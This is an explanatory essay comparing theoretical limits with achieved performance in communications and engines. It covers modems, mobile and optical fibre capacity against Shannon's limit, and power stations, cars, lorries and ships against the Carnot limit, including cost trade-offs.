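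The modem's 33,600 bits a second is 93 percent of the capacity of a good line, with a bandwidth of 3,429 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 32 dB. The gap looks wider when measured in power, because Shannon's formula allows the same speed at 29.5 dB, which is 2.5 dB lower. A perfect code could have saved 44 percent of the signal power at that speed, but at the same power it would have raised the speed by only 8 percent, because at such high ratios each further bit per symbol requires about twice the power.

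Prandoni attributes this success partly to the telephone line, which is nearly linear and hardly changes during a call. At 3,429 symbols a second, the modem's processor has about 0.3 milliseconds to work on each symbol.

Engineers repeatedly underestimated the maximum speed of modems. Some had considered 4,800 bits a second unsurpassable. Prandoni cites a paper that called this judgement hasty and then tentatively put the limit at 19,200. The 1994 article *V.34* reports that most participants in the V.34 standards work at first thought even 28,800 was ambitious.

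Better codes and processors explain part of the error, but the telephone network had also changed. Telephone companies used to fit long lines with coils that improved speech but blocked higher frequencies, so older textbooks gave the bandwidth as 2,700 hertz. Digital lines made more than 3,400 hertz available. In the table, going from 2,400 to 3,429 hertz adds 43 percent to capacity at any noise level. Shannon's formula was right, but the forecasters had assumed that telephone lines would not change.

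The "56k" modems of the late 1990s relied on internet providers having digital connections to the telephone network. A digital exchange measures the voice signal 8,000 times a second and records each measurement as 8 bits, or 64,000 bits a second. Rounding to 8 bits adds much of the noise that held back V.34. A provider could avoid the rounding by sending the 8-bit numbers directly. Modems reliably used about 7 of the 8 bits, which gives 56,000 bits a second. The exchange still rounded the customer's own signal, so uploads at first stayed at 33,600 bits a second.

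DSL, the broadband service that followed, bypassed the voice equipment by connecting to the wire ahead of the filters. The telephone companies' coils and filters had kept the band narrow, but a pair of copper wires can carry tens of megabits a second, as Prandoni notes. DSL uses frequencies up to a megahertz or more. With 1 megahertz of bandwidth and a signal-to-noise ratio of only 20 dB, the capacity would be 6.7 million bits a second, more than 180 times that of the good voice line. High frequencies fade quickly in copper, so the speed depends on the distance to the exchange.

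No modem exceeded the Shannon limit of the voice channel. DSL used a wider channel on the same copper pair. The capacity in Prandoni's table was therefore a physical limit for signals that had to pass through the voice equipment, but only a design limit for the pair itself.

### Why mobile networks accept a gap

Mobile operators must send signals through the air, which they share with everyone nearby. The 4G standard protects data with turbo codes, in blocks of at most 6,144 bits. 5G replaced these with LDPC codes, in blocks of up to 8,448 bits, because their highly parallel decoders handle higher speeds. Short control messages in 5G use polar codes. According to RF Essentials, modern turbo and LDPC codes operate 0.3 to 1.0 dB from the Shannon limit.

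Delay is one reason not to go closer to capacity. The code that came within 0.04 dB of the limit used blocks of ten million bits. Even at 100 million bits a second, each block takes a tenth of a second to arrive, while a 4G network schedules its transmissions in units of a thousandth of a second.

A phone's decoder also runs on a battery. Suppose the phone receives a billion digits a second, each digit belongs to four checks, and decoding takes ten rounds. The chip then has to update 40 billion probabilities a second. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the work and usually reduces the signal power needed by only a fraction of a decibel.

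Many messages are also short, and even the best code needs extra power for a short message, about 2 dB in the earlier example of a packet of some 120 symbols. Networks can also recover easily when decoding fails. A phone that cannot decode a block requests more check digits and combines them with those it already has. Operators can therefore let about one block in ten fail at the first attempt, instead of using extra power to prevent it.

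A better code would not help an operator much anyway. For a cell with 20 megahertz of spectrum, a signal ten times as strong as the noise and interference, and a code 1 dB from the limit, Shannon's formula gives the following totals across its coverage area.

| Change | Million bits per second | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | |
| A perfect code | 69 | 9% |
| Twice the spectrum, same total power | 93 | 46% |
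| Twice the spectrum, twice the power | 126 | 100% |
| Four antennas at each end | up to 253 | up to 300% |
| Four small cells in place of one | up to 253 | up to 300% |

Using several antennas helps because signals bounce off walls and the ground, so the path from each transmitting antenna to each receiving antenna is slightly different. With four antennas at each end, the receiver can separate four simultaneous streams in the same band, like solving four equations for four unknowns, but it gets the full gain only if the paths differ enough. Replacing one cell with four smaller ones lets each reuse the same spectrum for a quarter of the users, but this achieves the full gain only if interference from neighbouring cells does not increase.

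Spectrum licences, masts and antennas cost far more than a new decoder design. But improving the code could yield a gain of at most 9 percent here, while an operator can keep adding cells and antennas as long as customers will pay for the traffic.

### The power ceiling in glass fibre

Optical fibre has far more bandwidth than radio. Commercial systems use up to about 10 terahertz, roughly 3 billion times the bandwidth of a voice line, and send separate data on two polarisations of the light. For a long time, engineers could also raise capacity by using brighter light.

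Bright light changes the glass it passes through. The speed of light in glass depends slightly on the light's intensity, which physicists call the Kerr effect, so a strong signal distorts its own timing and that of signals at neighbouring wavelengths. As *Reducing Computational Complexity of Neural Networks in Optical Channel Equalization* (2022) explains, more power always increases the capacity of a linear channel, but in fibre there is an optimum. A common approximation for the signal-to-noise ratio is

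SNR = P/(N + aP³)

where P is the signal power, N is the noise from the amplifiers along the route, and a measures how strongly the fibre distorts the signal. At low power N dominates and more power helps. The distortion grows with the cube of the power, however, so it eventually overtakes the signal. The best ratio occurs where the distortion aP³ is half as large as N. Doubling the power from there multiplies the distortion by eight and lowers the ratio by 40 percent.

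In *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands*, Lavery, Maher and colleagues (2015) cite experiments showing that this peak is not fundamental, although engineers often call it the "nonlinear Shannon limit". The signals themselves cause the distortion, so a receiver with enough computing power can calculate and undo part of it. Lavery and colleagues still expect a practical ceiling of about 1 petabit (1,000 terabits) a second for a standard fibre, beyond which extra power adds almost no capacity. They attribute this ceiling to the power that silica can handle and the design of transmitters and receivers.

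The true capacity of a fibre is harder to determine than that of a voice line. *A Lower Bound on the per Soliton Capacity* (2015) describes it as an open research problem. Winzer writes that record experiments are starting to approach the fibre's Shannon limit, but the comparison is with numerical estimates of a lower bound on capacity, so the real limit may be higher.

A fixed limit on fibre capacity would matter soon, whatever its exact value, because demand is growing quickly. *Performance limits in optical communications due to fiber nonlinearity* (2015) puts that growth at almost 40 percent a year, or about a factor of ten every seven years.

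### Where the newest records come from

In March 2026 researchers from Japan, Britain and the United States presented a record of 450 terabits a second over standard fibre. NICT, the Japanese institute that led the work, reports in *World Record* (2026) that they sent 1,273 wavelengths through 39 kilometres of fibre already installed in London. They calculated the rate from the received signal, assuming an optimal error-correcting code. Because of the progress in coding since 1993, that assumption overstates the result only slightly.

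The experiment sent about 450 terabits a second over 42.4 terahertz of bandwidth, or 10.6 bits a second per hertz. The 2024 record of 402 terabits a second used 37.5 terahertz, or 10.7 bits a second per hertz. The gain came from new amplifiers for wavelengths that commercial systems leave unused, not from packing more bits into each hertz.

Putting several cores in one fibre also adds capacity. In October 2026 a Chinese team reported 3.2 petabits a second, counting both directions, over 10.3 kilometres of fibre with 24 cores. *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录* (周, 2026) compares this with a ceiling of about 100 terabits a second for commercial single-core fibre. The total is 32 times higher, but each core carries only about 133 terabits a second, so most of the improvement comes from adding cores, which is similar to laying more cables.

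### Silica's loss floor and the hollow core

Light also fades as it travels, and the amplifiers that restore it add noise. In the best glass fibre, most of the loss comes from scattering. As molten silica cools, tiny random variations in its density freeze into place and deflect some of the light. This scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so it is about half as strong at 1,550 nanometres as at 1,310. At much longer wavelengths the glass itself absorbs the light, so the total loss is lowest near 1,550 nanometres.

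Purer glass cannot remove this scattering. The lowest loss recorded in silica fibre fell from 0.154 dB per kilometre in 1985 to 0.1396 in 2024, a 9 percent reduction. Because nothing more transparent could replace silica, some researchers tried to guide the light through air.

A hollow fibre must keep light from escaping sideways. In the most successful design, thin-walled glass tubes, with smaller tubes nested inside them, surround an empty core. Light that strikes a wall reflects from both of its surfaces. If the wall is the right thickness, about 500 nanometres for the usual wavelengths, the two reflections reinforce each other and send the light back into the core, so very little of it travels in glass.

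*Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) gives losses for such fibres of 0.65 dB per kilometre in 2019 and 0.174 in 2022. In 2025 a team from Microsoft and the University of Southampton got below the minimum loss for silica. Their paper, *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* (Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues), reports 0.091 dB per kilometre over a 15-kilometre length. At that rate, 12 percent of the light would remain after 100 kilometres, compared with 4 percent in the best silica.

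| | Best silica fibre | Hollow-core fibre of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss (dB per km) | 0.14 | 0.091 |
| Bandwidth with loss below 0.2 dB per km | 26 THz | 66 THz |
| Delay per km (microseconds) | about 4.9 | about 3.3 |

In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer YOFC announced a hollow-core fibre with a loss of 0.032 dB per kilometre (快科技, *创全球最低传输损耗纪录！长飞空芯光纤衰减突破至0.032dB/km*, 2026). Losses this low are hard to measure on short samples. Petrovich and colleagues measured between 0.055 and 0.11 dB per kilometre for an earlier 4-kilometre fibre, depending on the method. If YOFC's figure is right, the loss of hollow-core fibre has fallen 20-fold in seven years.

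Hollow fibres also have a minimum loss. Some light leaks out between the tubes, some scatters off their rough surfaces, and some escapes where outside pressure bends the fibre very slightly. A wider core reduces leakage and scattering but makes the fibre more sensitive to those bends, though a stiffer fibre can offset this. Petrovich and colleagues calculate that widening the core from 29 to 50 micrometres could bring the loss down to 0.018 dB per kilometre. Installers could then bend the fibre no more tightly than a radius of 16 centimetres, compared with about 4 centimetres for the fibre the researchers made.

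The air core also weakens the Kerr effect, because very little of the light travels through glass. In *Real Time Fully Loaded C band Low Latency Long Haul Transmission* (2025), researchers launched more than 2.5 watts into hollow-core fibre and sent data over more than 7,000 kilometres by passing the signal repeatedly through about 360 kilometres of fibre. A test in China reached 64 terabits a second in each direction over a 1,007-kilometre link. Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (2026) quotes the technicians as saying this is twice the capacity of the best solid-core fibre.

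As with DSL, Shannon's theorem still applies to the new channel. The hollow core changes the inputs to the capacity calculation by reducing amplifier noise, raising the usable power and widening the band. Silica's minimum loss and maximum usable power follow from the physics of the material, but they limit only designs that send light through solid glass.

Replacing the channel is much slower than replacing a decoder, because someone has to make and lay the new fibre. *UK university lab hails 'first major development in optical fibre technology'* (Warwick, 2026) reports an expectation that hollow-core fibre will play a dominant role in communications networks within five years. *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, 2026) reports that the consultancy CRU considers large-scale use years away because of cost and limited production. Present quantities support CRU's more cautious view.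 YOFC had delivered a little over 10,000 kilometres of hollow-core fibre by September 2026, whereas, according to figures Winzer cites, the world installed more than 400 million kilometres of optical fibre in 2016 alone.

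## Heat engines in power stations and the Carnot limit

Power-station engineers have achieved much of the gain in efficiency since the nineteenth century by raising the Carnot limit, increasing the higher of the two temperatures that set it. Hollow-core fibre similarly raised the capacity of a link.

### Why no engine can beat the Carnot formula

In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

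1 − Tcold/Thot

Thot is the temperature of the body that supplies the heat, and Tcold is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. Both are in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero and puts 0 °C at 273 K.

The formula follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. A body that gives up heat loses entropy equal to the heat divided by its temperature, and a body that absorbs heat gains entropy in the same way. Suppose an engine takes 1,000 joules of heat from gas at 1,900 K, roughly the temperature in the best modern gas turbines. The gas loses 1,000/1,900, or 0.526, joules per kelvin of entropy. Surroundings at 288 K (15 °C) must gain at least that much entropy, so they must absorb at least 0.526 × 288, or 152, joules. At most 848 joules can become work, so the efficiency limit is about 85 percent.

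Friction creates extra entropy, and so does heat flowing from a hot object to a cooler one. The engine has to pass this entropy to the surroundings too, and with surroundings at 288 K, each extra joule per kelvin reduces the engine's work output by 288 joules. Engineers can do little about the lower temperature, which is that of the local air or river, but they can raise the upper one. Raising it from 800 K to 1,900 K increases the Carnot limit from 64 to 85 percent.

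### Three centuries of engines

Rudolf Diesel designed his engine using Carnot's theory, and the first one, in 1897, was 26 percent efficient, according to Asimov Press. Steam power stations started at a much lower efficiency and improved for about 80 years (Gordon, 1992, *Forward into the Past*). The latest gains have come from combined-cycle plants, which burn natural gas in a gas turbine and use its exhaust to run a steam turbine. Siemens Energy set the current record of 64.18 percent at Keadby 2 in England in May 2024 (Guinness World Records, *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*).

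| Year | Engine or power station | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1712 | Newcomen's engine | 0.5% |
| 1776 | Watt's engine | 2.5% |
| 1880 | American steam stations | 3% |
| 1897 | Diesel's first engine | 26% |
| 1947 | American steam stations | 22% |
| Late 1950s | American steam stations | 33% |
| 1998 | Nordjylland 3, Denmark (coal) | 47% |
| 2011 | Irsching, Germany (combined cycle) | 60.75% |
| 2016 | Bouchain, France (combined cycle) | 62.22% |
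| 2018 | Nishi-Nagoya, Japan (combined cycle) | 63.08% |
| 2024 | Keadby 2, England (combined cycle) | 64.18% |

The record efficiencies come from tests in good conditions. Gülen (2021), in *Gas Turbines*, notes that Irsching had cold water from the Danube and that the Nishi-Nagoya figure does not subtract the electricity the plant itself uses. Six American combined-cycle plants had efficiencies between 52 and 57 percent in ordinary operation over nine months of 2017.

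Efficiency figures for gas plants also usually leave out the heat that water vapour in the exhaust would release if it condensed. Counting that heat as part of the fuel's energy would lower Keadby's figure to about 58 percent. American utilities do count it, so the older steam stations in the table appear slightly less efficient than they would by the European method.

### How a combined-cycle plant works

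A coal-fired boiler loses potential work because its steam is much cooler than its flame. Gülen (2021), in *Steam Turbine*, calculates a Carnot limit of 87.3 percent for a flame at about 2,000 °C. But the steel tubes that contain the steam limit it to about 600 °C, so the temperature falls by about 1,400 °C before the heat does any work. In a gas turbine the burnt gas pushes on the blades directly, but the exhaust leaves at about 650 °C, still hot enough to make good steam.

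Gülen's figures for a large modern plant show what happens to 100 joules of natural gas in both machines. A compressor first squeezes outside air to about 24 times atmospheric pressure, which heats it to more than 400 °C. Burners add the natural gas and raise the mixture to 1,600 °C or more. The hot gas expands through the turbine and turns a shaft that drives the compressor and a generator. The generator delivers 43 joules of electricity, and the other 57 leave in the exhaust.

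The exhaust then flows over tubes of water in a boiler that burns no fuel. The boiler captures 92 percent of the heat, or 52 joules. It makes steam at three pressures because water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, so the gas can keep boiling water as it cools. The steam turbine turns 41.5 percent of this heat into electricity, which adds 22 joules. A condenser cools the used steam back to water, and a pump returns the water to the boiler.

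As an equation, the efficiency of the whole plant is

[G + (1 − G) × B × S] × (1 − a)

where G is the efficiency of the gas turbine, B the share of exhaust heat that the boiler captures, S the efficiency of the steam turbine and a the share of the output that the plant's own pumps and fans use. With the figures above, and 1.6 percent for a, this gives [0.433 + 0.567 × 0.923 × 0.415] × 0.984, or 64 percent.

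### Where the other 36 joules go

Most of the missing energy leaves through the condenser as heat at about 30 °C, but even a perfect engine could turn only 5 percent of that heat into work. Finding the real losses requires calculating, at each stage, how much work a perfect engine could still have done. The table compares losses measured as energy with losses measured as potential work, using Gülen's figures rounded to the nearest half joule.

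| Place | Energy that leaves (J) | Work lost (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | 0 | 24 |
| Friction, leaks and cooling air in the gas turbine | 0 | 5.5 |
| Heat transfer and friction on the steam side | 0 | 3.5 |
| Chimney | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Condenser | 30.5 | 1.5 |
| Pumps and fans | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 36 |

Burning the fuel causes by far the largest loss. In principle, nearly all the chemical energy of natural gas could become work, and a fuel cell can convert it without a flame. A flame turns that energy into heat, which raises the compressed air from about 700 K to 1,900 K, so much of the heat enters the air well below its final temperature. The average temperature used to calculate the entropy change is about 1,210 K. By Carnot's formula, at most 76 percent of heat supplied at that temperature can become work.

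Better machinery can't remove the loss from irreversible burning. In *A Revised Outlook on the Future Prospects for Gas Turbine Development*, Gülen considers a gas turbine that is 41.4 percent efficient without a steam turbine. Eliminating its other losses would raise that to about 53.4 percent, but irreversible burning would still keep it below the ideal of 58.7 percent for its pressure. The largest possible improvements are in the parts that touch the hot gas, since compressors are already at least 93 percent efficient.

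Keadby's efficiency of 64.18 percent is three quarters of the 85 percent Carnot limit between 1,900 K and 288 K, a gap of a factor of 1.3, or 1.2 dB. It is 84 percent of the design limit, the 76 percent that a perfect plant of the same kind could reach. The gap is a factor of nearly 1.6 if the plant's output is compared with all the chemical energy in the gas.

### The efficiency at maximum power

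An engine that reached the Carnot limit would deliver no power. To avoid creating entropy, it would have to take in heat at the same temperature as its heat source, and heat does not flow between bodies at the same temperature. A working engine therefore has to be cooler than its heat source when it takes in heat and warmer than its surroundings when it gives off heat.

In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn calculated which temperatures would give the most power. *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics* (2014) notes that Jacques Yvon had already found the same formula. The model has a perfect engine between two heat exchangers, each of which passes heat in proportion to the temperature difference across it. Suppose each passes 1 megawatt per kelvin and the outside temperatures are again 1,900 K and 288 K.

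| Engine takes in heat at | Engine gives off heat at | Heat taken in (MW) | Power (MW) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 K | 288 K | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 1,700 K | 326 K | 200 | 162 | 81% |
| 1,320 K | 514 K | 580 | 354 | 61% |
| 1,100 K | 1,056 K | 800 | 32 | 4% |

Power is highest in the third row, where the efficiency is

1 − √(Tcold/Thot)

or 61 percent. Keadby does better than that without breaking any law, because the formula describes one way of running one kind of engine. The owner of the engine in the table could choose the second row instead. Heat exchangers 2.2 times as large would then restore the full 354 megawatts at 81 percent efficiency. The choice depends on the price of heat exchangers and the price of fuel.

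The Curzon–Ahlborn formula isn't an upper bound even for engines that do run at maximum power. *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (2010) uses a different model and derives a range of possible efficiencies, from 42 to 74 percent at these temperatures. In that model, the efficiency equals the Curzon–Ahlborn value when the losses on the hot and cold sides are equal. *Efficiency of a thermodynamic motor at maximum power* (2011) concludes that the Carnot limit is the only general upper bound.

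The formula became popular because it fits many real plants reasonably well, as *Fundamental aspects of steady-state conversion of heat to work at the nanoscale* (2016) confirms. In Curzon and Ahlborn's original examples, a British coal station reached 36 percent efficiency, compared with the formula's 40 percent. A Canadian nuclear station reached 30 percent, exceeding the formula's supposed maximum of 28 percent.

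### What holds the temperature down

The nickel alloys in turbine blades melt at roughly 1,350 °C and weaken well below that, yet the gas around them is at 1,600 °C. Manufacturers cast the most exposed blades as single crystals, which resist slow stretching better than ordinary metal, and coat them with a ceramic that conducts heat poorly. Air from the compressor flows through channels inside each blade, leaves through small holes and spreads over the surface as a cool film. Such methods have raised the turbine inlet temperature from 1,300 °C in an older class of machines to 1,650 °C or more in the newest.

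The cooling air reduces efficiency because compressing it takes work and it then dilutes the hot gas. In one of Gülen's estimates for a current turbine, cooling takes 24 percent of the air, and the gas cools from 1,710 to 1,571 °C between the burners and the first moving blades. Ceramic parts that needed less air could raise efficiency without a hotter flame. Raising the pressure makes cooling harder because the compressor then delivers hotter air.

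Air pollution also limits the temperature. In a very hot flame, nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Governments regulate these emissions. Designers reduce them by mixing fuel and air thoroughly before burning, so no part of the flame is much hotter than the rest. They also inject some fuel further downstream, so the gas spends less time at its highest temperature.

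Manufacturers are now aiming for 1,700 °C, but another 100 degrees would improve efficiency only slightly. With a suitable rise in pressure, it would raise the ideal efficiency of a combined-cycle plant from about 76 to 77 percent, and that of a real plant by about 0.8 points. Record efficiency rose by 3.4 points in the 13 years from Irsching to Keadby, although GE, which built the turbine at Bouchain, says a gain of 1 percent normally takes ten years of development.

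Gülen expects current types of plants to stop near 65 percent efficiency and thinks 70 percent would need a different cycle. One candidate burns the fuel in a closed volume, so that the pressure rises during burning and less work is lost. The most practical way to do this may be to burn the fuel in detonation waves, an idea German engineers studied in the 1940s. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries still aims for 70 percent, and in April 2026 it opened a five-year combustion laboratory with Kyoto University to pursue that goal (*MHI Innovative Combustion Dynamics Laboratory is Established at Kyoto University*, 2026).

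### The plateau in American steam stations

American steam power stations offer some evidence for the claim that engines stalled far short of their physical limit. Their average efficiency reached about 33 percent in the late 1950s and then stopped rising, although the Carnot limit for steam at 565 °C is 66 percent. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists these stations, with a plateau from 1960 until the data end in 1970.

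Gordon attributes the plateau mainly to the limits of metals. A few of the best stations reached 40 percent efficiency, but going further needed exotic steels whose cost rose steeply. Units of the 1960s typically ran 100 degrees Fahrenheit (56 °C) hotter than those of the 1950s, which made corrosion fifty times as severe. Philadelphia Electric designed its Eddystone 1 station of 1959 for steam at 649 °C, but soon lowered the temperature to about 610 °C to protect the metal.

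Breakdowns then cancelled much of the benefit. Manufacturers had begun designing each larger generation of equipment before they had experience with the previous one. Units above 600 megawatts were idle for repairs up to five times as much as units of around 100 megawatts. Supercritical boilers, which run at such high pressure that water turns to steam without boiling, fell from 63 percent of new installations in 1970–74 to 6 percent in 1981–82, mainly because they needed unexpected maintenance.

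A utility might stop there because raising efficiency from 38 to 40 percent cuts the fuel bill by 5 percent, and the better steel and extra repairs may cost more than that. The cheaper the fuel, the sooner the utility loses money on the improvement. Environmental rules prolonged the plateau, since equipment that cleans the exhaust uses some of a station's power, but they can't have started it, because the main American law dates from 1970.

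Gordon gives a theoretical limit of about 48 percent for steam stations, so the best stations were much closer to that limit than to the Carnot limit of 66 percent. The 48 percent limit came from the stations' design, and combined-cycle plants later exceeded it.

Coal stations elsewhere also kept improving. Yeh and Rubin (2007), in *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves*, expected further gains after the plateau. Denmark's Nordjylland 3 reached 47 percent in 1998 with the help of cold seawater. In 2026 a station at Yuncheng in China became the first coal plant with a design efficiency above 50 percent, as 柴, 梁 and 李 (2026) report in *世界首台630℃二次再热百万千瓦机组投产发电*. It heats steam to 631 °C in pipes made of a new steel, while an earlier standard steel could be used only up to about 620 °C.

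The Chinese figure does not subtract the electricity that the station itself uses. The station's reported coal consumption, 256 grams of standard coal per kilowatt-hour supplied, corresponds to an efficiency of 48 percent, only one percentage point more than the Danish station achieved 28 years earlier. Coal stations have therefore improved very slowly, and the large improvement since 1960 came from gas turbines.

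The claim that engine efficiency stalled thus fits the average American coal station, which was still at 32 percent in 2019, but not power-station engines in general. The best stations have risen from 40 to 64 percent since the plateau began. American gas-fired generation averaged 47 percent in 2019, well below the record, partly because that figure includes simple gas turbines that run only when demand is high. Adding a boiler and a steam turbine to one that runs a few hundred hours a year would save too little fuel to cover their cost.

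## Why car, lorry and ship engines stop at lower efficiencies

Car engines do so little work in a year that expensive fuel-saving equipment takes a long time to pay for itself. The same is true of gas turbines that run only when electricity demand is high. An ordinary petrol engine's design also limits it to a lower efficiency than a combined-cycle power station can reach.

### The ideal petrol engine

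The piston of a petrol engine compresses a mixture of air and fuel, a spark ignites it, and the hot gas pushes the piston back before a valve lets the exhaust out. MIT's *The Internal combustion engine (Otto Cycle)* derives the efficiency of an ideal engine of this kind:

1 − r^(1−g)

The compression ratio, r, is the volume of the gas before compression divided by its volume afterwards. The heat-capacity ratio, g, determines how much a gas warms when compressed. Compression by a factor of r multiplies the temperature in kelvin by r^(g−1), and expansion by the same factor divides it by the same number.

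For cool air g is 1.4, so a compression ratio of 10 multiplies the temperature by 2.51. Suppose the air enters at 300 K and burning the fuel adds 2,000 K. Compression heats the air to 754 K, burning raises it to 2,754 K, and expansion cools it to 1,096 K. The exhaust is 796 K hotter than the incoming air, so it carries away 40 percent of the added heat, and the other 60 percent becomes work. The Carnot limit between the highest and lowest of these temperatures is 89 percent. The engine falls short of it because, as in a gas turbine, much of the heat enters below the highest temperature and the exhaust leaves hot.

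A compression ratio of 20 would raise the ideal efficiency to 70 percent. But strong compression heats the mixture until some of it ignites without the spark, which engineers call knock. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Internal Combustion Engines* (2009), 93-octane petrol knocks at a ratio of about 10.5.

### What reduces 60 percent to about 20

The gas in a running engine is much hotter than the cool air assumed in the formula, and its molecules absorb some of the heat by vibrating. This lowers g to about 1.3 and the ideal efficiency to 50 percent. The best petrol engines reached 35 to 40 percent when MIT OpenCourseWare published its lecture. The fuel burns over about a sixth of a turn of the crankshaft, so some of the heat arrives after the piston has begun to move away. Heat also escapes into the cylinder walls, the exhaust valve opens while the gas could still push the piston, and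 the engine uses some of its work to pump gas in and out.

Most driving needs only a fraction of an engine's full power. A petrol engine needs about 14.7 kilograms of air for each kilogram of fuel, so when it burns less fuel it must take in less air. A flap called the throttle restricts the airflow, so the pistons have to pull against a partial vacuum, typically at about half of atmospheric pressure.

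Friction also takes up a larger share of the engine's work at low power. Suppose the gas does 40 joules of work for every 100 joules of fuel, and friction and pumping use a constant 4 kilowatts. An engine burning fuel at a rate of 100 kilowatts then delivers 36 kilowatts, an efficiency of 36 percent. If it burns fuel at 25 kilowatts, it delivers 6 kilowatts, and its efficiency falls to 24 percent.

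Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Where the Energy Goes* estimates that 16 to 25 percent of the energy in a petrol car's fuel reaches the wheels in mixed driving, 14 to 20 percent in the city and 22 to 30 percent on the highway. According to a US Department of Energy table, 60 to 62 percent of the fuel's energy is lost as heat through the radiator and exhaust, 4 percent goes to pumping and 3 percent to engine friction. Pumping and friction together use about a third as much energy as reaches the wheels.

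### Engines in tests and in use

Diesel engines avoid knock by injecting the fuel after compressing the air, so they can use compression ratios of 15 to 20. They also control power mainly by varying the amount of fuel, without throttling the air. But they need heavier pistons and cylinder heads.

Hybrid cars keep the petrol engine, but an electric motor can drive the car at low speeds, where the engine is least efficient. The battery also stores energy that the brakes would otherwise waste. According to *Where the Energy Goes*, 24 to 38 percent of the fuel energy reaches a hybrid's wheels.

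| Engine | Best efficiency | Efficiency in use |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol car | 35–40% | 16–25%, at the wheels |
| Petrol hybrid | 40–48% | 24–38%, at the wheels |
| Heavy lorry | about 46%, record 53% | about 39%, at the wheels, cruising |
| Large ship | about 53% | 50–53%, at the engine shaft |

Bosch (2020) gives the 46 percent figure for ordinary lorry engines. The 39 percent figure is a rough estimate from typical values. A loaded lorry at 90 kilometres an hour needs about 105 kilowatts to overcome air and rolling resistance, and burning 30 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres at that speed supplies about 270 kilowatts.

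The *Marine Engine Programme*, a catalogue from the manufacturer MAN, plots one ship engine's fuel use between a quarter of full power and full power. The plot's scale runs only from 158 to 170 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour, which corresponds to efficiencies between 53 and 50 percent. A ship engine therefore loses little efficiency at part load, while a petrol car's efficiency in use is about half its best.

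### The newest records

In April 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Weichai presented a lorry diesel engine with a peak efficiency of 53.09 percent, a figure that the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified (DieselNet, *Weichai launches a 53% BTE heavy-duty diesel engine*, 2024). Its earlier records were 50.23 percent in 2020 and 52.28 percent in November 2022 (Power Progress, *Weichai unveils diesel engine with 53.09% thermal efficiency*, 2024).

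Petrol engines for hybrids have improved faster. In April 2026 Geely launched a mass-produced engine with a peak efficiency of 48.41 percent, less than a year after announcing one of 47.26 percent. DieselNet's *Geely launches new i-HEV intelligent hybrid system with 48.41% peak thermal efficiency* (2026) lists a compression ratio of 15.5, a stronger spark, fuel injection at 500 times atmospheric pressure and 16 percent less friction. With g at 1.3, the ideal formula gives 56 percent for that ratio, so the engine reaches about 86 percent of its approximate design limit. *中企内燃机技术领域取得重磅突破，日本优势被削弱* (柳白, 2026) reports that Chery announced 48.57 percent the same month for an engine still in development, and put petrol engines then on sale at 38 to 45 percent.

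Geely's engine also uses valve timing that lets the gas expand more than it was compressed, which extracts more work without causing knock. Toyota used a similar method in the 2007 Camry hybrid, with an expansion ratio of 12.5 and a compression ratio of 9.5. This raised peak efficiency from 35 to 38 percent but cut maximum power from 160 to 147 horsepower. The electric motor made up the difference. Without the motor, the buyer would have had to accept less power or pay for a larger engine.

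### What five percentage points are worth

Raising average efficiency from 40 to 45 percent cuts fuel use by a ninth in an engine of any size, but the money saved depends on how much fuel the owner buys.

Operating a lorry in 2025 cost $2.336 a mile, or $1.854 without fuel, according to the American Transportation Research Institute's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (ATRI, 2026). Fuel therefore cost 48 cents a mile, or 21 percent of the total, which is more than the report's figure of 40 cents for buying the lorry and trailer.

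The example below assumes the better engine costs $10 more per kilowatt of maximum power. The car burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year at $1.20 a litre, and the lorry drives 100,000 miles at ATRI's fuel cost. The ship's engine runs for 6,000 hours a year at three quarters of full power, on fuel at $500 a tonne.

| | Car | Lorry | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 100 kW | 350 kW | 40,000 kW |
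| Fuel bill per year at 40% | $1,200 | $48,200 | $19 million |
| Saving per year at 45% | $133 | $5,360 | $2.1 million |
| Extra price of engine | $1,000 | $3,500 | $400,000 |
| Time to recover it | 7.5 years | 8 months | 10 weeks |

The main difference is how much each engine is used. The car engine's annual output equals about 36 hours at full power, while the ship engine's equals 4,500 hours. Petrol costs about three times as much as ship fuel for the same energy, but that offsets only a small part of the difference in use.

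The ship owner in the example could afford a far more expensive improvement. Bureau Veritas' *Shipping Energy Efficiency Technologies* gives a cost of $1.5 million to $3 million for equipment that recovers a ship's waste heat. If the better engine cost an extra $3 million, the owner would still recover that amount in 17 months. A car buyer who expects to sell after five years would not recover even the $1,000, unless the next buyer paid more for the better engine.

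Fuel is about 13 percent of the car's annual cost, assuming that cost is $9,000 in total, and half of the ship's, assuming its other costs are $19 million a year. Under these assumptions, fuel's share of costs rises from cars to lorries to ships, as efficiency does.

### Whether size explains the difference

That order is weak evidence about buyers, because the engines also get larger and their loads steadier. *Comparative analysis of the heat balance results* (Korlak, 2023) attributes the high efficiency of ship engines to low speed, a long piston stroke and hot combustion. A cylinder ten times as large in every direction holds 1,000 times as much gas but has only 100 times the wall area through which heat can escape.

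But the gas in a large cylinder has longer to cool. One of the ship engines Korlak studied has a stroke of 3.47 metres and turns 80 times a minute, so its pistons average about 9 metres a second. A car engine with a 9-centimetre stroke has about the same piston speed at 3,000 turns a minute. Each stroke in the ship engine therefore lasts almost 40 times as long, which cancels much of the advantage of having less wall per unit of gas.

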